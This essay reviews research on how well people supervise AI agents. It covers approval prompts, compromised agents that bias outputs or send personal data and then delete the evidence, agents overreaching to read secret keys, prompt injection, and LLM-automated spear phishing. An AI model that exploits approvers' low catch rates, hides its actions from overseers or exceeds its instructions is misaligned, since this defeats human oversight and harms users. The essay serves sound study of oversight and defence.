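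Yan's participants sometimes went against their own stated wishes. Of the overreach actions that reached people through an "ask" rule, 56 matched an example to which the same person had earlier answered "never", and participants approved 24 of them. The earlier question had stated that the user hadn't asked for the action (for example, that they "didn't ask it to open" their financial accounts), while the later prompt only described the proposed action. Participants may have changed their minds, but the approvals are also what one would expect if people don't compare a request with their instructions unless something reminds them to.

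### The late recruits

Yan assigned the first participants to the three groups at random, then recruited more people only for the group that wrote rules. These late recruits made up 19 of its 35 members and could have differed from the other participants. Leaving them out doesn't weaken the main result. Among the original participants, the rules group blocked 25.0 percentage points less overreach than the per-action group (95% interval 9.8 to 40.2), compared with 20.1 points in the full sample.

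The original sample was oddly uneven, though, with 34, 44 and 16 people in its three groups after exclusions. If people were equally likely to be assigned to each group, a rules group of 16 or fewer would occur by chance well under 1% of the time. More people may have dropped out when they had to write rules first, and those who stayed may have been unusually patient or agreeable. That would affect the comparison between groups more than it would affect the 60% catch rate under per-action approval.

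### One dangerous command in a coding session

The largest experiment produced the lowest catch rate. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they believed was a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

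The automatic reviewer also blocked nearly everything that the testers caught. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed, so using both would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that the reviewer missed seem to have been harder for people to recognise too, although these numbers are small.

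Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, so their d′ can't be calculated. Ordinary Claude Code users refuse about 3% of prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts at the same rate, their d′ would be about 0.8, less than half that of Yan's participants, and their c would be about 1.5, a very strong lean towards approving.

The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the people tested late may also have been less careful from the start, because testers who approve everything reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic has an automatic reviewer to promote, which may have biased the set-up, but a result this lopsided would hold up despite a fair amount of bias.

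### Two studies of nearby decisions

In the user study in *Options, Not Clicks*, 16 participants responded to requests from recorded agent sessions, and some of the requests went well beyond the task. In one session, an agent fixed the bug it had been given, then tried to read a secret key and change a file that runs whenever the user opens a terminal. In another, an agent emailed confidential revenue figures to two outsiders. The software logged every decision, but the paper reports only how often people granted lasting permission. They did so in 46.3% of decisions when they could limit the permission to particular files or recipients, and in 13.3% when it covered the whole tool. The paper does not report refusals, so readers cannot tell whether the narrower options helped people stop the bad requests.

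In an older experiment, *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024), 300 people wrote a message, such as a reply to their mother about work, and then compared it with an agent's version that gave away confidential details. Nearly half (48.0%) preferred the agent's version or thought both were good. The rate of harmful disclosure was 15.7% in people's own drafts. It would rise to 38.4% if only those who strictly preferred the agent's version sent it, and to 55.0% if those who liked both also sent it.

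The models that wrote those drafts are long out of date. But unlike in Yan's study, each participant later rated how harmful the disclosures were, and Zhang and colleagues used those ratings as the standard. So people had accepted leaks that they considered harmful once someone pointed them out. Most explained their choice by the tone or wording of the message, and only 28.3% both chose their own, less revealing draft and mentioned privacy.

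### Which way the results are biased

Most of the artificial features in these experiments probably made people more careful than they would be at work. The clearest example is the share of bad requests, which was half in Hossain's experiment, and people who see that many soon learn to expect them. Approvers probably miss more when attacks are rare, as airport screeners do. Yan's results suggest that vigilance doesn't rise steadily with the share of bad requests, since overreach made up 39% of prompts under per-action approval and 70% under model review, but refusals didn't rise. Vigilance may drop sharply only when bad requests are far rarer than in either group.

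Participants in both studies also had nothing to do but judge requests, whereas people ordinarily approve an agent's actions while trying to get something else done. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than the others. These self-reports may understate the problem, since people seldom exaggerate their own carelessness. Anthropic's testers, who did have other work to do, caught far fewer bad requests than the participants in either study, even though the commands were blatant.

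A single short session leaves little time for habits to form. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their comments on the code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over that period, so a general drift towards leniency is unlikely. However, the agents' code may have improved, and the study did not measure its quality directly. If even part of the rise was habit, an experiment lasting 11 or 20 minutes would overstate how well people do after several months.

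On the other hand, people may have approved more in these experiments than they would in real life, because they couldn't lose their own money, files or reputation. A person who would refuse to spend a real $25 on a lounge pass may approve it in a simulation out of curiosity, or because that seems to be what the assistant is for. This applies even more to Anthropic's testers, who were working on somebody else's code in a test environment. It's the best reason to think that developers would catch more than 13.6% of blatant commands in their own projects.

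Hossain's volunteers were also enforcing restrictions that somebody else had set, and the screens with the short description and the full tool call didn't show the restriction. A real user would at least partly remember writing "summary totals only", so the 45% catch rate with the short description may be too low for people who set their own restrictions. This difference should matter much less for the event log and the linked summary, because both displayed the restriction.

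The volunteers could bias the result in either direction. People who give up 20 minutes unpaid to judge agent requests are probably more interested in the subject than most, and may know more about how agents go wrong. But they had nothing to gain from getting the answers right.

It matters more that Yan's experiment had no attacker, though how this affects the results depends on the attack. The assistant honestly described the actions it took beyond its instructions, and many of them were mildly useful. People would presumably refuse a request to send their savings to a stranger more often than they refused travel insurance. But an attacker who can choose the wording would ask for something that resembles the airport call, which 88% of people approved when they had to decide on every action.

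## Experiments in which people must notice trouble themselves

An approval prompt tells the person that a decision is due, but often there is no such signal. A standing rule may let an action through, or the harm may lie in the agent's finished work, such as a biased shortlist of job candidates. People then have to decide for themselves when to look closely. In the largest experiment of this kind, where attackers had compromised the agent, people noticed something odd in between 9% and 25% of tasks, depending on how the software warned them. Programmers did better with ordinary mistakes, fixing 39% of hidden defects. People who watched an agent use the web also fell for fewer manipulative pages than people who browsed alone.

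### Nine tasks with a compromised agent

For *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues recruited 303 people through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, and gave each of them three of nine everyday or professional tasks. An AI agent did much of the work, and the researchers had set it up to act against the user in every task. In some attacks, the agent distorted its answer. It favoured one job candidate, reported a dangerously high depression score for a patient who was not severely depressed, or added $10 to one taxi firm's fare so that a rival looked cheaper. In other attacks, the agent did harm out of the user's sight. In the mail task, it sent personal details to an outsider and then deleted the messages that would have revealed this.

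Each participant got one of three warnings. The mildest was a disclaimer shown once, at the start. The second was a constant reminder, with an icon and a short caution beside every response from the agent. The third was an alert, a dialog box that appeared when the agent's output was suspicious and that people had to acknowledge before continuing. Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable". The table gives the share of tasks in which they said yes or were unsure.

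| Warning | Everyone | Technical professionals | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time disclaimer | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Constant reminder | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

People correctly described the attack in only 2.7% of tasks with the disclaimer and 17.2% with the alert. (Li and colleagues sometimes quote the 2.7% as if it covered everyone, but it applies only to the disclaimer group.) The disclaimer had little chance of working, since only 24% of the people who got it noticed it. The alert's results are more discouraging, because it stopped people at the suspicious output and they still reported nothing odd in three-quarters of tasks.

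The alert helped most when the problem was easy to check. When the agent wrote cover letters that spelled "University" in German, people noticed something in 6.3% of cases with the disclaimer and 40% with the alert. For a web search that returned invented citations, the figure rose from 9.8% to 50%. It rose much less for the inflated taxi fare (7.9% to 15%) and the mail task (9.3% to 15%). Only about 20 people did each task with the alert, so 15% means three people and 50% means ten.

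When people saw only the disclaimer, they noticed trouble no more often in the cover letter task than in the mail task, even though the odd spelling was visible in the letters, while the mail agent had deleted the evidence. The visible sign made no apparent difference until an alert made people look for it.

### What the percentages count

According to the paper's abstract, 8.6% of participants perceived the attacks, but this doesn't match the figures in the paper. The method describes three groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, while the results use denominators of 183, 60 and 60. The percentages are also shares of tasks rather than of people. With the constant reminder, 18.4% of the 29 technical professionals would be 5.3 people, but each person did three tasks, and 16 of 87 tasks is 18.4%. Every other percentage in the table also corresponds to a whole number of tasks.

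The 8.6% is therefore almost certainly 47 of 549 tasks. Elsewhere Li and colleagues count 85 people who perceived an attack, so 28% of participants noticed something at least once in three attempts. That is still low, but it's about three times 8.6%.

The mismatch in group sizes is a bigger problem for the comparison between warnings. Li and colleagues say they randomly assigned people to the three warnings and got balanced groups, but balanced assignment would almost never produce groups of 183, 60 and 60. If people entered the groups in some other way, the groups may have differed before anyone saw a warning. The gap between 8.6% and 25.0% is wide enough that the alert probably helped, but how much is unknown.

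The study also relied on people's own reports, after the event, of whether they had noticed anything, and it counted "unsure" as noticing. Every task contained an attack, so there is no false alarm rate to show whether the warnings only made people more willing to report a problem. The rise in correct descriptions suggests that at least part of the gain was real.

Another feature of the questionnaires could have inflated the rates. Each task had its own questions, and the published example later reveals the manipulation to the participant. The paper does not make clear whether people answered after each task or at the end. If they answered after each task, they began the second and third tasks knowing that the agent could act against them, and most still missed the attack.

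This also undermines the paper's claim that people know which tasks are risky but act no more safely. Participants rated the attack on the medical report as the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed it only 7.3% of the time. But in the example question, participants learn about the attack at the same time as they are asked to rate its severity. The ratings therefore probably show what people thought in hindsight rather than what they knew while working. Wu and colleagues' survey of developers is better evidence that knowing about a risk doesn't make people careful.

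The experiment measured awareness rather than action, so it has no catch rate in the sense used for approval prompts. Someone might reject a poor cover letter without suspecting an attack, or notice something odd and submit the letter anyway.

### Hidden defects in an agent's code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the best study that records what people did about a problem. In it, 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it contained a defect that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment pointing to the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a hidden defect but passed the checks. The instructions had said that the checks covered only basic functionality, so participants had no good reason to treat a pass as proof that the code was correct.

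These were ordinary defects, not attacks. In one task, the agent had to write code that kept a running total of a member's charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

People fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks with usable results (39%). The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the refund task, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

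In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), people rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were nearly as confident when they had missed the defect as when they had fixed it. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a somewhat better guide to whether they had caught it. Sixteen people caught one hidden defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. But finding a defect probably makes people feel they were thorough, so the rating may be a poor measure of how carefully they had set out to check.

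Time differed more, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where people dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone on the repair. People also went longer without typing when they succeeded, perhaps because they were reading. The amount of typing and cursor movement didn't distinguish successes from failures, so counting clicks and keystrokes may be a poor way to measure attention. Gaze data from smart glasses and heart rate data from a watch gave no reliable signal either.

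Dissanayake and colleagues then traced where each attempt had gone wrong.

| Where the attempt failed | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| No check beyond the compulsory one | 6 |
| General checks only, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| A test of a plausible but unrelated risk | 5 |
| Evidence of the defect, which the person misread | 5 |
| A defect recognised but not successfully fixed | 4 |

In 37 of the 43 misses, people took an extra step before accepting the code, but usually one that couldn't have exposed the defect. Many asked the agent to "check" its own work without saying what to look for.

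After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. Participants then fixed 51.4% of the hidden defects in the second round, up from 27.8% in the first. They didn't check more often, but their checks were more likely to test the right requirement, and they interpreted the results better. One participant said that failing a task they had felt sure of suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". This suggests that debriefing reviewers after planted tests may help, although the gain may partly reflect practice with the tasks, and a suspicion of traps may not last through months of ordinary work.

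### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

A visible failure ought to remind people that the agent can be wrong. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. A single success might be enough to make people stop suspecting the agent.

The evidence for that is thin. The 11 tasks came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. It was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.046) and remained significant after adjusting for task difficulty (p = 0.020). The counts are also slightly inconsistent. The paper's overall rate for defects that followed a visible failure is 40% (14 of 35), but these two groups add up to 13.

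Fading suspicion alone does not explain the drop to 9%. When the hidden defect came before the visible failure in that round, people fixed 39% of defects, so if a failure made people suspicious and the suspicion then faded, the rate should fall back to about 39%. Perhaps an agent that recovers from a mistake reassures people more than one that never made any. If not, some of the drop must come from the small sample or the particular tasks. Across all the later defects, a visible failure made no difference to the rate at which people fixed them.

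### Watching an agent use the web

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the best counterweight to these results. Dark patterns are interface designs that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that consents to data sharing or an item slipped into a shopping basket. The researchers built 16 websites with one dark pattern each. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, on the other eight. They supervised by watching a recording of the agent at work, which they could pause, or skip if they disagreed with its actions.

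In Tang and colleagues' table of results, people avoided the dark pattern more often as supervisors than alone in ten of the 16 tasks, avoided it every time under both conditions in four, and avoided it less often as supervisors in two. The paper's text, however, states that supervisors were less likely to fall for it in 14 tasks. Averaged over the tasks, people avoided it 72% of the time alone and 85% of the time as supervisors. Only about 11 people did each task under each condition, so one person can move a rate by about nine points.

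Much of that improvement probably came from the agent. When the researchers tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided the dark pattern in 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. The result depended on the person in those five tasks, which involved pre-ticked consent, confusing wording and terms hidden in small print, among other things. People avoided the dark pattern in them 33% of the time when working alone and 54% of the time when supervising the agent. The rate rose from 33% to 80% for the pre-ticked box, but fell from 40% to 25% for a site that falsely presented registration as compulsory.

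Even so, a gain of about 20 points is worth having. People often stopped the agent because it had done something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, and they could do this without identifying the trick. Li and colleagues asked only whether people noticed an attack, a measure that would count some of these successes as failures. The same caution would presumably stop some harmless actions too, but the experiment couldn't count those because every site had a dark pattern.

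Supervising the agent narrowed what people noticed. Participants reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked and missed manipulations elsewhere on the page. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." The screen showed the agent's written plan next to its actions, and eight people said they switched between the two and often missed steps. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Participants had no other work to do and weren't spending their own money, so these results apply to supervision by people who can give it their full attention.

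### Agreeing a plan in advance

If people can't reliably spot trouble as it happens, reducing how often it arises may help. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The strategies differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and how closely the person stayed involved. The choice of strategy had a more reliable effect on how often people ran into problematic actions than on how well they corrected those actions once they could see them. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people's success at stepping in didn't improve to the same degree.

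Whether participants intervened depended partly on whether they could tell that a risky moment needed their judgement. Having the controls to stop the agent wasn't enough. This fits the supervisors in Tang's study, who mostly accepted the agent's actions until something looked wrong, and the participants in Li's, who weren't looking for problems.

Developers already do some of this planning. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), they describe configuring agents in advance to prevent particular mistakes, and revising the agent's plan with it before work begins. Planning should help most against overreach, which a person can often see in the plan. It's less clear how much it helps against prompt injection, because a plan can't mention instructions that the agent finds later, such as in a vendor's note. The plan then protects the user only if software or an alert person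 holds the agent to it.

### Automation bias and complacency

Long before AI agents existed, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discussed systems in which a machine does the routine work and an operator remains responsible for abnormal conditions. Operators learn the system and stay in practice by doing routine work, so automation leaves them with the hardest part of the job and less preparation for it.

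Two later concepts describe what can go wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without enough checking. Complacency is failing to monitor a system because it usually works. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish them by the kind of error the machine makes. Automation bias appears when the machine gives incorrect advice, and complacency appears when it fails to give advice that is needed. In Li's experiment, someone who accepts the agent's biased ranking of candidates shows automation bias, and someone who never checks what the mail agent has sent shows complacency.

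Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) write in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* that both problems occur when several tasks compete for a person's attention. Li's participants fit this description. One explained missing the alerts by saying, "I was more focused on solving problems." But Li and colleagues never varied how busy people were, so quotations like this one are the only evidence that competing work was the cause. Some of their attacks would also have been hard to detect even for someone with no other work. For example, a participant would have had to look up the taxi fare independently to know it was wrong.

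Dissanayake's results allow a rougher but more direct test of how far automation bias explains the misses. Automation bias means checking too little, which describes the six misses where people relied on the compulsory check, and probably also the 23 where they made only general checks, especially if they asked the agent to vouch for itself. In the other 14 misses, people tested a specific risk, and in nine of those they had evidence of the defect in front of them. These people were suspicious enough, but they chose the wrong test, misread the result or couldn't repair the code, so urging them to trust the agent less would hardly have helped. By this count, automation bias could account for at most about two-thirds of the misses.

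Tiredness explains even less. Bainbridge cited studies in which, after about half an hour, even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where very little happens. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a commentary on her paper, applies this passage to drivers of self-driving cars. Li's participants spent only 20 to 25 minutes on their tasks and were busy throughout, and Dissanayake's participants did better in the second half of the session than in the first. Neither experiment covers supervising an agent that runs all day, which is much closer to the situation Bainbridge described.

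Tang's study shows that deference isn't always harmful. People let the agent's choices steer their attention, much as the theory predicts, and still avoided more dark patterns than they did alone. Operator was more careful than they were on most of the sites, so following it helped. Deference becomes dangerous when an attacker controls the agent, and people can't easily tell whether one does.

### When expertise helps

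In Dissanayake's study, more skilled programmers supervised better. Beginners in Python fixed 16.7% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and participants rated their own skill, so the exact figures are uncertain. The trend is plausible, because it takes some knowledge of programming to think of a test that would expose a defect and to understand the result. People who often handed multi-step work to AI agents were not measurably more thorough or more successful than people who seldom did.

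Li and colleagues found no such benefit from a technical background. They even describe an "Expert's Paradox", in which experts are more vulnerable than other people. Technical professionals did notice something less often with every kind of warning, but only by three to four percentage points. Across all three kinds, they noticed something in 44 of 357 tasks (12.3%), compared with 84 of 552 (15.2%) for everyone else. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

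The evidence for the paradox comes mainly from the two coding tasks. In one, the agent recommended a malicious software package whose name resembled a genuine one, and none of the technical professionals noticed a problem, compared with 8.1% of other participants. In the other, the agent misjudged the quality of a job applicant's code, and 9.1% of technical professionals noticed, compared with 13.5% of other participants. These percentages probably reflect only a few people in each case. Li and colleagues also steered the coding tasks towards people with programming experience, so some of the "general users" in the comparison may have been capable programmers. The safe conclusion is that a technical job didn't protect people, even on tasks close to their own work.

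Parasuraman and Manzey found in their review that automation bias and complacency affected experts as well as novices, and that simple practice or training did not remove them. In Dissanayake's study, even advanced programmers missed more than four in ten hidden defects.

The two results are easier to reconcile if expertise helps only with the kind of fault it covers. A good programmer can tell whether a total handles refunds correctly. To recognise a counterfeit package, though, they have to ask where it comes from and who benefits if it's installed, and years of writing sound code don't prompt them to ask that. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that experts judge what the agent produces but trust the way it was produced, though they didn't test this directly.

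Their evidence that a "security mindset" protects people also needs some care. People who said they had relied on their own judgement noticed something in 19.6% of tasks, compared with 14.1% across all participants, and those who put little trust in the agent's output noticed more often than those who trusted it (23.2% against 7.0%). But participants rated their trust after the task, and anyone who had spotted something wrong would naturally report less of it. People who said beforehand that they often double-checked AI output noticed attacks no more frequently than those who didn't, and confidence in one's own ability to find problems made no difference either. A manager choosing someone to supervise an agent would therefore learn little from asking candidates how careful they are, and more from a trial with a few planted faults of the relevant kind.

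Any protection that skill gives may also fade. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) takes up Bainbridge's irony and argues that overseeing agents erodes the abilities that oversight needs. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed regular AI users before their experiment, and one said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now generated everything. Neither source measures the loss, and a proper test would follow programmers through a year or more of working with agents to check whether they still catch the defects they caught at the start.

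## What phishing research shows about who is fooled

A phishing message pretends to come from a trustworthy sender to get someone to open a link, type a password or run a file. Phishing is the best-measured way that people give attackers access, largely because employers already collect the data. Many send their staff fake phishing emails using software that logs every click. Staff are doing their ordinary jobs when the emails arrive, don't know which ones are tests, and may get only one test a month. Some of these studies follow the same people for years. None of the approval experiments comes close to combining all these features.

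These studies usually can't separate people who are good at spotting phishing from people who seldom click on anything, though. A click rate is a miss rate per phishing email delivered, and employers rarely count the genuine emails that staff wrongly ignore.

### Ten emails at a hospital system

In the fullest trial, *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight months of tests in 2023 at UC San Diego Health. Each of the 19,789 employees got one fake email a month, in one of four randomly assigned sequences drawn from ten emails. Anyone who clicked the link failed the test.

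| What the email claimed | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Your Outlook account is suspended | 1.8% |
| Hackers have stolen your password | 1.9% |
| Benefits enrolment is approaching | 7.6% |
| A colleague has shared a document | 9.0% |
| A doctor has shared a medical file | 9.2% |
| A DocuSign document needs review | 9.6% |
| The building evacuation plan has changed | 10.3% |
| You have a speeding ticket | 18.6% |
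| A new dress code will take effect | 27.7% |
| The vacation and sick-leave policy has changed | 30.8% |

The vacation email fooled 17 times as many people as the Outlook one. Differences between people are much smaller. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) covered 17 campaigns and 19,341 employees at a large university. Employees who had clicked on one test clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who hadn't.

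That comparison somewhat understates how much the person matters, since it sets the best lure against the worst but only splits people into two broad groups. Based on the San Diego figures, about 65% of employees would have failed at least once over the eight months if they had all been equally gullible and only the emails had differed. The actual figure was 56%, so people do differ, but the failures were spread across most of the workforce.

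The same pattern appears with agents. Yan's participants approved some kinds of overreach far more readily than others, and an attacker who controls an agent can choose which kind of request to make. The only use an employer might make of individual differences is to give the job of approving actions to somebody else, and a lone user doesn't have that option.

### Who clicks

For *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun of ETH Zurich ran a 15-month experiment with a company that works in logistics, finance, transport and IT. The company sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees.

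People who used a computer all day for one specialised program, such as staff in the company's shops, were the most vulnerable. They did worse than office workers and even people who hardly used a computer at work. Lain and colleagues suggest that shop staff may expect to deal with email as part of the job, while people who seldom get any are warier of it. Employees aged 18 and 19 clicked most, and those in their fifties did worse than people in their twenties or over 60. Gender made no difference once the analysis allowed for the type of job.

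These findings would not help much in choosing someone to review an agent's requests. The one about specialised work may be relevant, since approving prompts all day is also repetitive work in a single program, but using a shop till is very different from supervising a coding agent. Skill may also matter more in reviewing an agent's requests than in spotting phishing. It seemed to help Dissanayake's programmers find hidden defects, whereas recognising a fake email from HR takes no comparable expertise.

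Hydari and colleagues examined whether some people click repeatedly because one click makes the next more likely, or because they were always likely to click. They found it was mostly the second. After they allowed for stable differences between employees, a click raised the chance of clicking on the next test by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. In their main estimate, the effect was 4.1 points when the two emails shared no persuasive tactics, such as urgency or an appeal to authority, and 11.1 points when they used exactly the same ones. So someone who approves one kind of bad request may not be a great risk with another kind.

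### How small rates add up

In San Diego, 9.7% of employees failed in the first month. By the eighth month, 56% had failed at least once, but only 9.8% had failed three or more times. Hundreds of people avoided seven fake emails and then clicked on the eighth. In the ETH study, employees clicked on 5.7% of the emails, but 32.1% of employees clicked at least once.

A company is more exposed than an individual because an attacker may need only one employee to approve a malicious request. If 50 employees each face one such request, and each independently has a 10% chance of approving it, the chance that at least one approves is about 99.5%.

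A lone user with an agent isn't exposed to colleagues' mistakes, so their own risk grows only with the number of attacks that reach them. But the attacker may not care which user gives in. One instruction planted on a popular web page can reach every agent that reads the page, and each agent's user then faces a separate decision. With thousands of unconnected users, the attacker has many chances to succeed, much as they would with the employees of a large company.

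### What training changes

The San Diego trial was designed to test training. It randomly assigned employees to one of five groups for the whole study, and the group determined which web page they saw if they clicked. One group saw an error message with no advice. The other four saw either a page of tips or an interactive exercise, in either a general version or a version based on the email that had just fooled them.

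Across the ten emails, the trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often on average. The difference is statistically significant, but much smaller than the 29-point gap between the weakest and strongest emails. On the vacation email, 31.0% of untrained employees and 30.8% of trained employees clicked.

People spent less than a minute on the training page in over three-quarters of sessions. In 37% to 51% of sessions, depending on the version, they closed it immediately. They reached the end and pressed the completion button in only 24%. Fatigue doesn't seem to be the reason, because people were no less likely to finish a repeat session than their first.

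The one exception was that, among people given an interactive exercise, those who had completed one were 19% less likely to fail later tests than those who hadn't. Perhaps the exercise taught them something, or perhaps conscientious people both finish exercises and avoid phishing. Ho and colleagues lean cautiously towards the first explanation, because if conscientiousness were the cause, people who completed a page of tips should also have done better afterwards, and they didn't. I doubt that settles it, because completing the exercise meant answering every question, while completing the tips meant only scrolling to a button, so completing the exercise would have selected more strongly for conscientiousness. People who completed several pages of tips did worse with each one, but that is also hard to interpret, since only people who keep failing tests get several pages.

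The hospital's compulsory annual course had no measurable effect either. Employees who had taken it in the past month failed about as often as those who were overdue. This comparison has no untrained group, so it can't rule out a lasting benefit that everyone shared.

Lain and colleagues, who also assigned training at random, got a worse result. The trained half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the untrained half. The training page may have reassured people. Of the survey respondents who remembered it, 43% said that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the survey, so this explanation is only a plausible guess. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, also found no benefit from training among 12,511 people at an American financial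 technology firm.

#### The case for training

*Phishing in Organizations* tested only voluntary training. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) studied compulsory training, following more than 1,300 employees of 20 European companies through 2024. Anyone who fell for a fake email had to finish a short course before going back to work. The failure rate dropped from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter, which Tóth and colleagues attribute to the training.

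The study had no untrained group for comparison, which is a serious problem because the success rates of its 31 email templates ranged from 0% to 36%, and the mix of templates changed from month to month. A few less convincing emails at the end of the year could account for the whole improvement.

They also report that about 70% of people who fell for one email never fell for another. This is no evidence that the course worked. Each employee got about ten emails, and the average failure rate was 5.1%. If everyone had failed at that rate throughout, with no learning, about 78% of those who failed once would never have failed again.

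Ho and colleagues describe a later experiment by Lain's group in which employees who received training did no better than employees who only got an email warning of consequences if they failed again. If that result holds, the useful part of training may be the reminder that phishing exists. Compulsory training could still be better than voluntary training, but this experiment is evidence against it.

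Hydari and colleagues found that people who clicked on one test were normally more likely to click on the next. This tendency almost vanished when the training page appealed to emotions or simple rules of thumb and also urged people to report suspicious mail. It grew slightly stronger when the page marked up the warning signs in the email. However, each of the 17 campaigns had its own email and page, so the analysis has few independent examples of any page design. I'd treat the result as an idea worth testing in a randomised trial.

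#### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in what they measured. Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs* describes a meta-analysis of 69 studies. Training had a fairly large effect overall (0.75 standard deviations) and reliably improved knowledge, attitudes and intentions. But in studies that compared the behaviour of separate groups, the effect was 0.36 and not statistically significant. Training may still improve behaviour, but it clearly teaches people what they should do much more readily than it gets them to do it.

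I estimate that ordinary workplace training helps by a couple of percentage points, perhaps less. Dissanayake's programmers improved far more after seeing how their code had performed, but the phishing trials make me doubt that such a gain would last. If users catch few malicious actions, I expect that adding a tutorial on prompt injection would help little.

A label on the email did much better. Lain and colleagues randomly assigned a third of their participants to see a short warning above each fake email, a third to see a longer warning with reasons, and the rest to see none. The group without warnings clicked 3,964 times, while the two warned groups clicked 1,427 and 1,289 times. Including reasons added no significant benefit. But the company put these warnings only on its fake emails, so the warning was always right. Nearly all approval prompts appear on harmless actions, so a prompt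 is much weaker evidence that an action is malicious.

### Phishing written by AI

Tailoring a phishing message used to take a lot of work because somebody had to look up the target and write the message, so most people got generic ones. Language models have removed most of that work.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested phishing emails on about 7,700 employees of a German university. Given only an email address, their software searched the web, wrote a profile of the person, picked a plausible sender and composed a message, at a cost of about $0.03 per email. For comparison, a researcher with phishing expertise spent seven minutes on each of 100 people, and other employees got a generic email written by a person or a model.

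| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a model | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Personalised by a model | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24.2% |

(Czybik and colleagues give 10.0% for the model's personalised emails, but that figure counts the undelivered ones too.)

The claim that personalisation almost tripled the click rate overstates its effect. Most people in the generic groups had no information about them online, and those people clicked less on any email. Among employees with a public profile, roughly 6% clicked on generic emails. Compared with that rate, personalisation by a model increased clicks by about three-quarters.

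The automated emails did much worse than the researcher's, but Czybik and colleagues used modest models that an attacker could run privately, and they regard their result as a lower bound. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) found that fully automated emails and emails by human experts each drew clicks from 54% of recipients, against 12% for a control email. With 101 people in four groups, one click changes a group's rate by about four percentage points, so the tie could be luck, but the difference between 12% and 54% is far too large to be.

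For someone approving an agent's actions, how personalised the text is matters more than who wrote it. The researcher had five minutes to read about each target, but an agent under an attacker's control may already have access to the user's mailbox, files and current task. When it asks for approval to send report.csv to the auditor, it is referring to a real project and a real auditor that nobody had to research.

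### When a few people report it

A company can benefit even if only some employees notice an attack. In the ETH study, the company added a button to its email program for reporting suspicious messages. Participants used it on 9.4% of the fake emails and kept reporting throughout the 15 months with no sign of fatigue. Those who got a reply confirming they were right later reported more.

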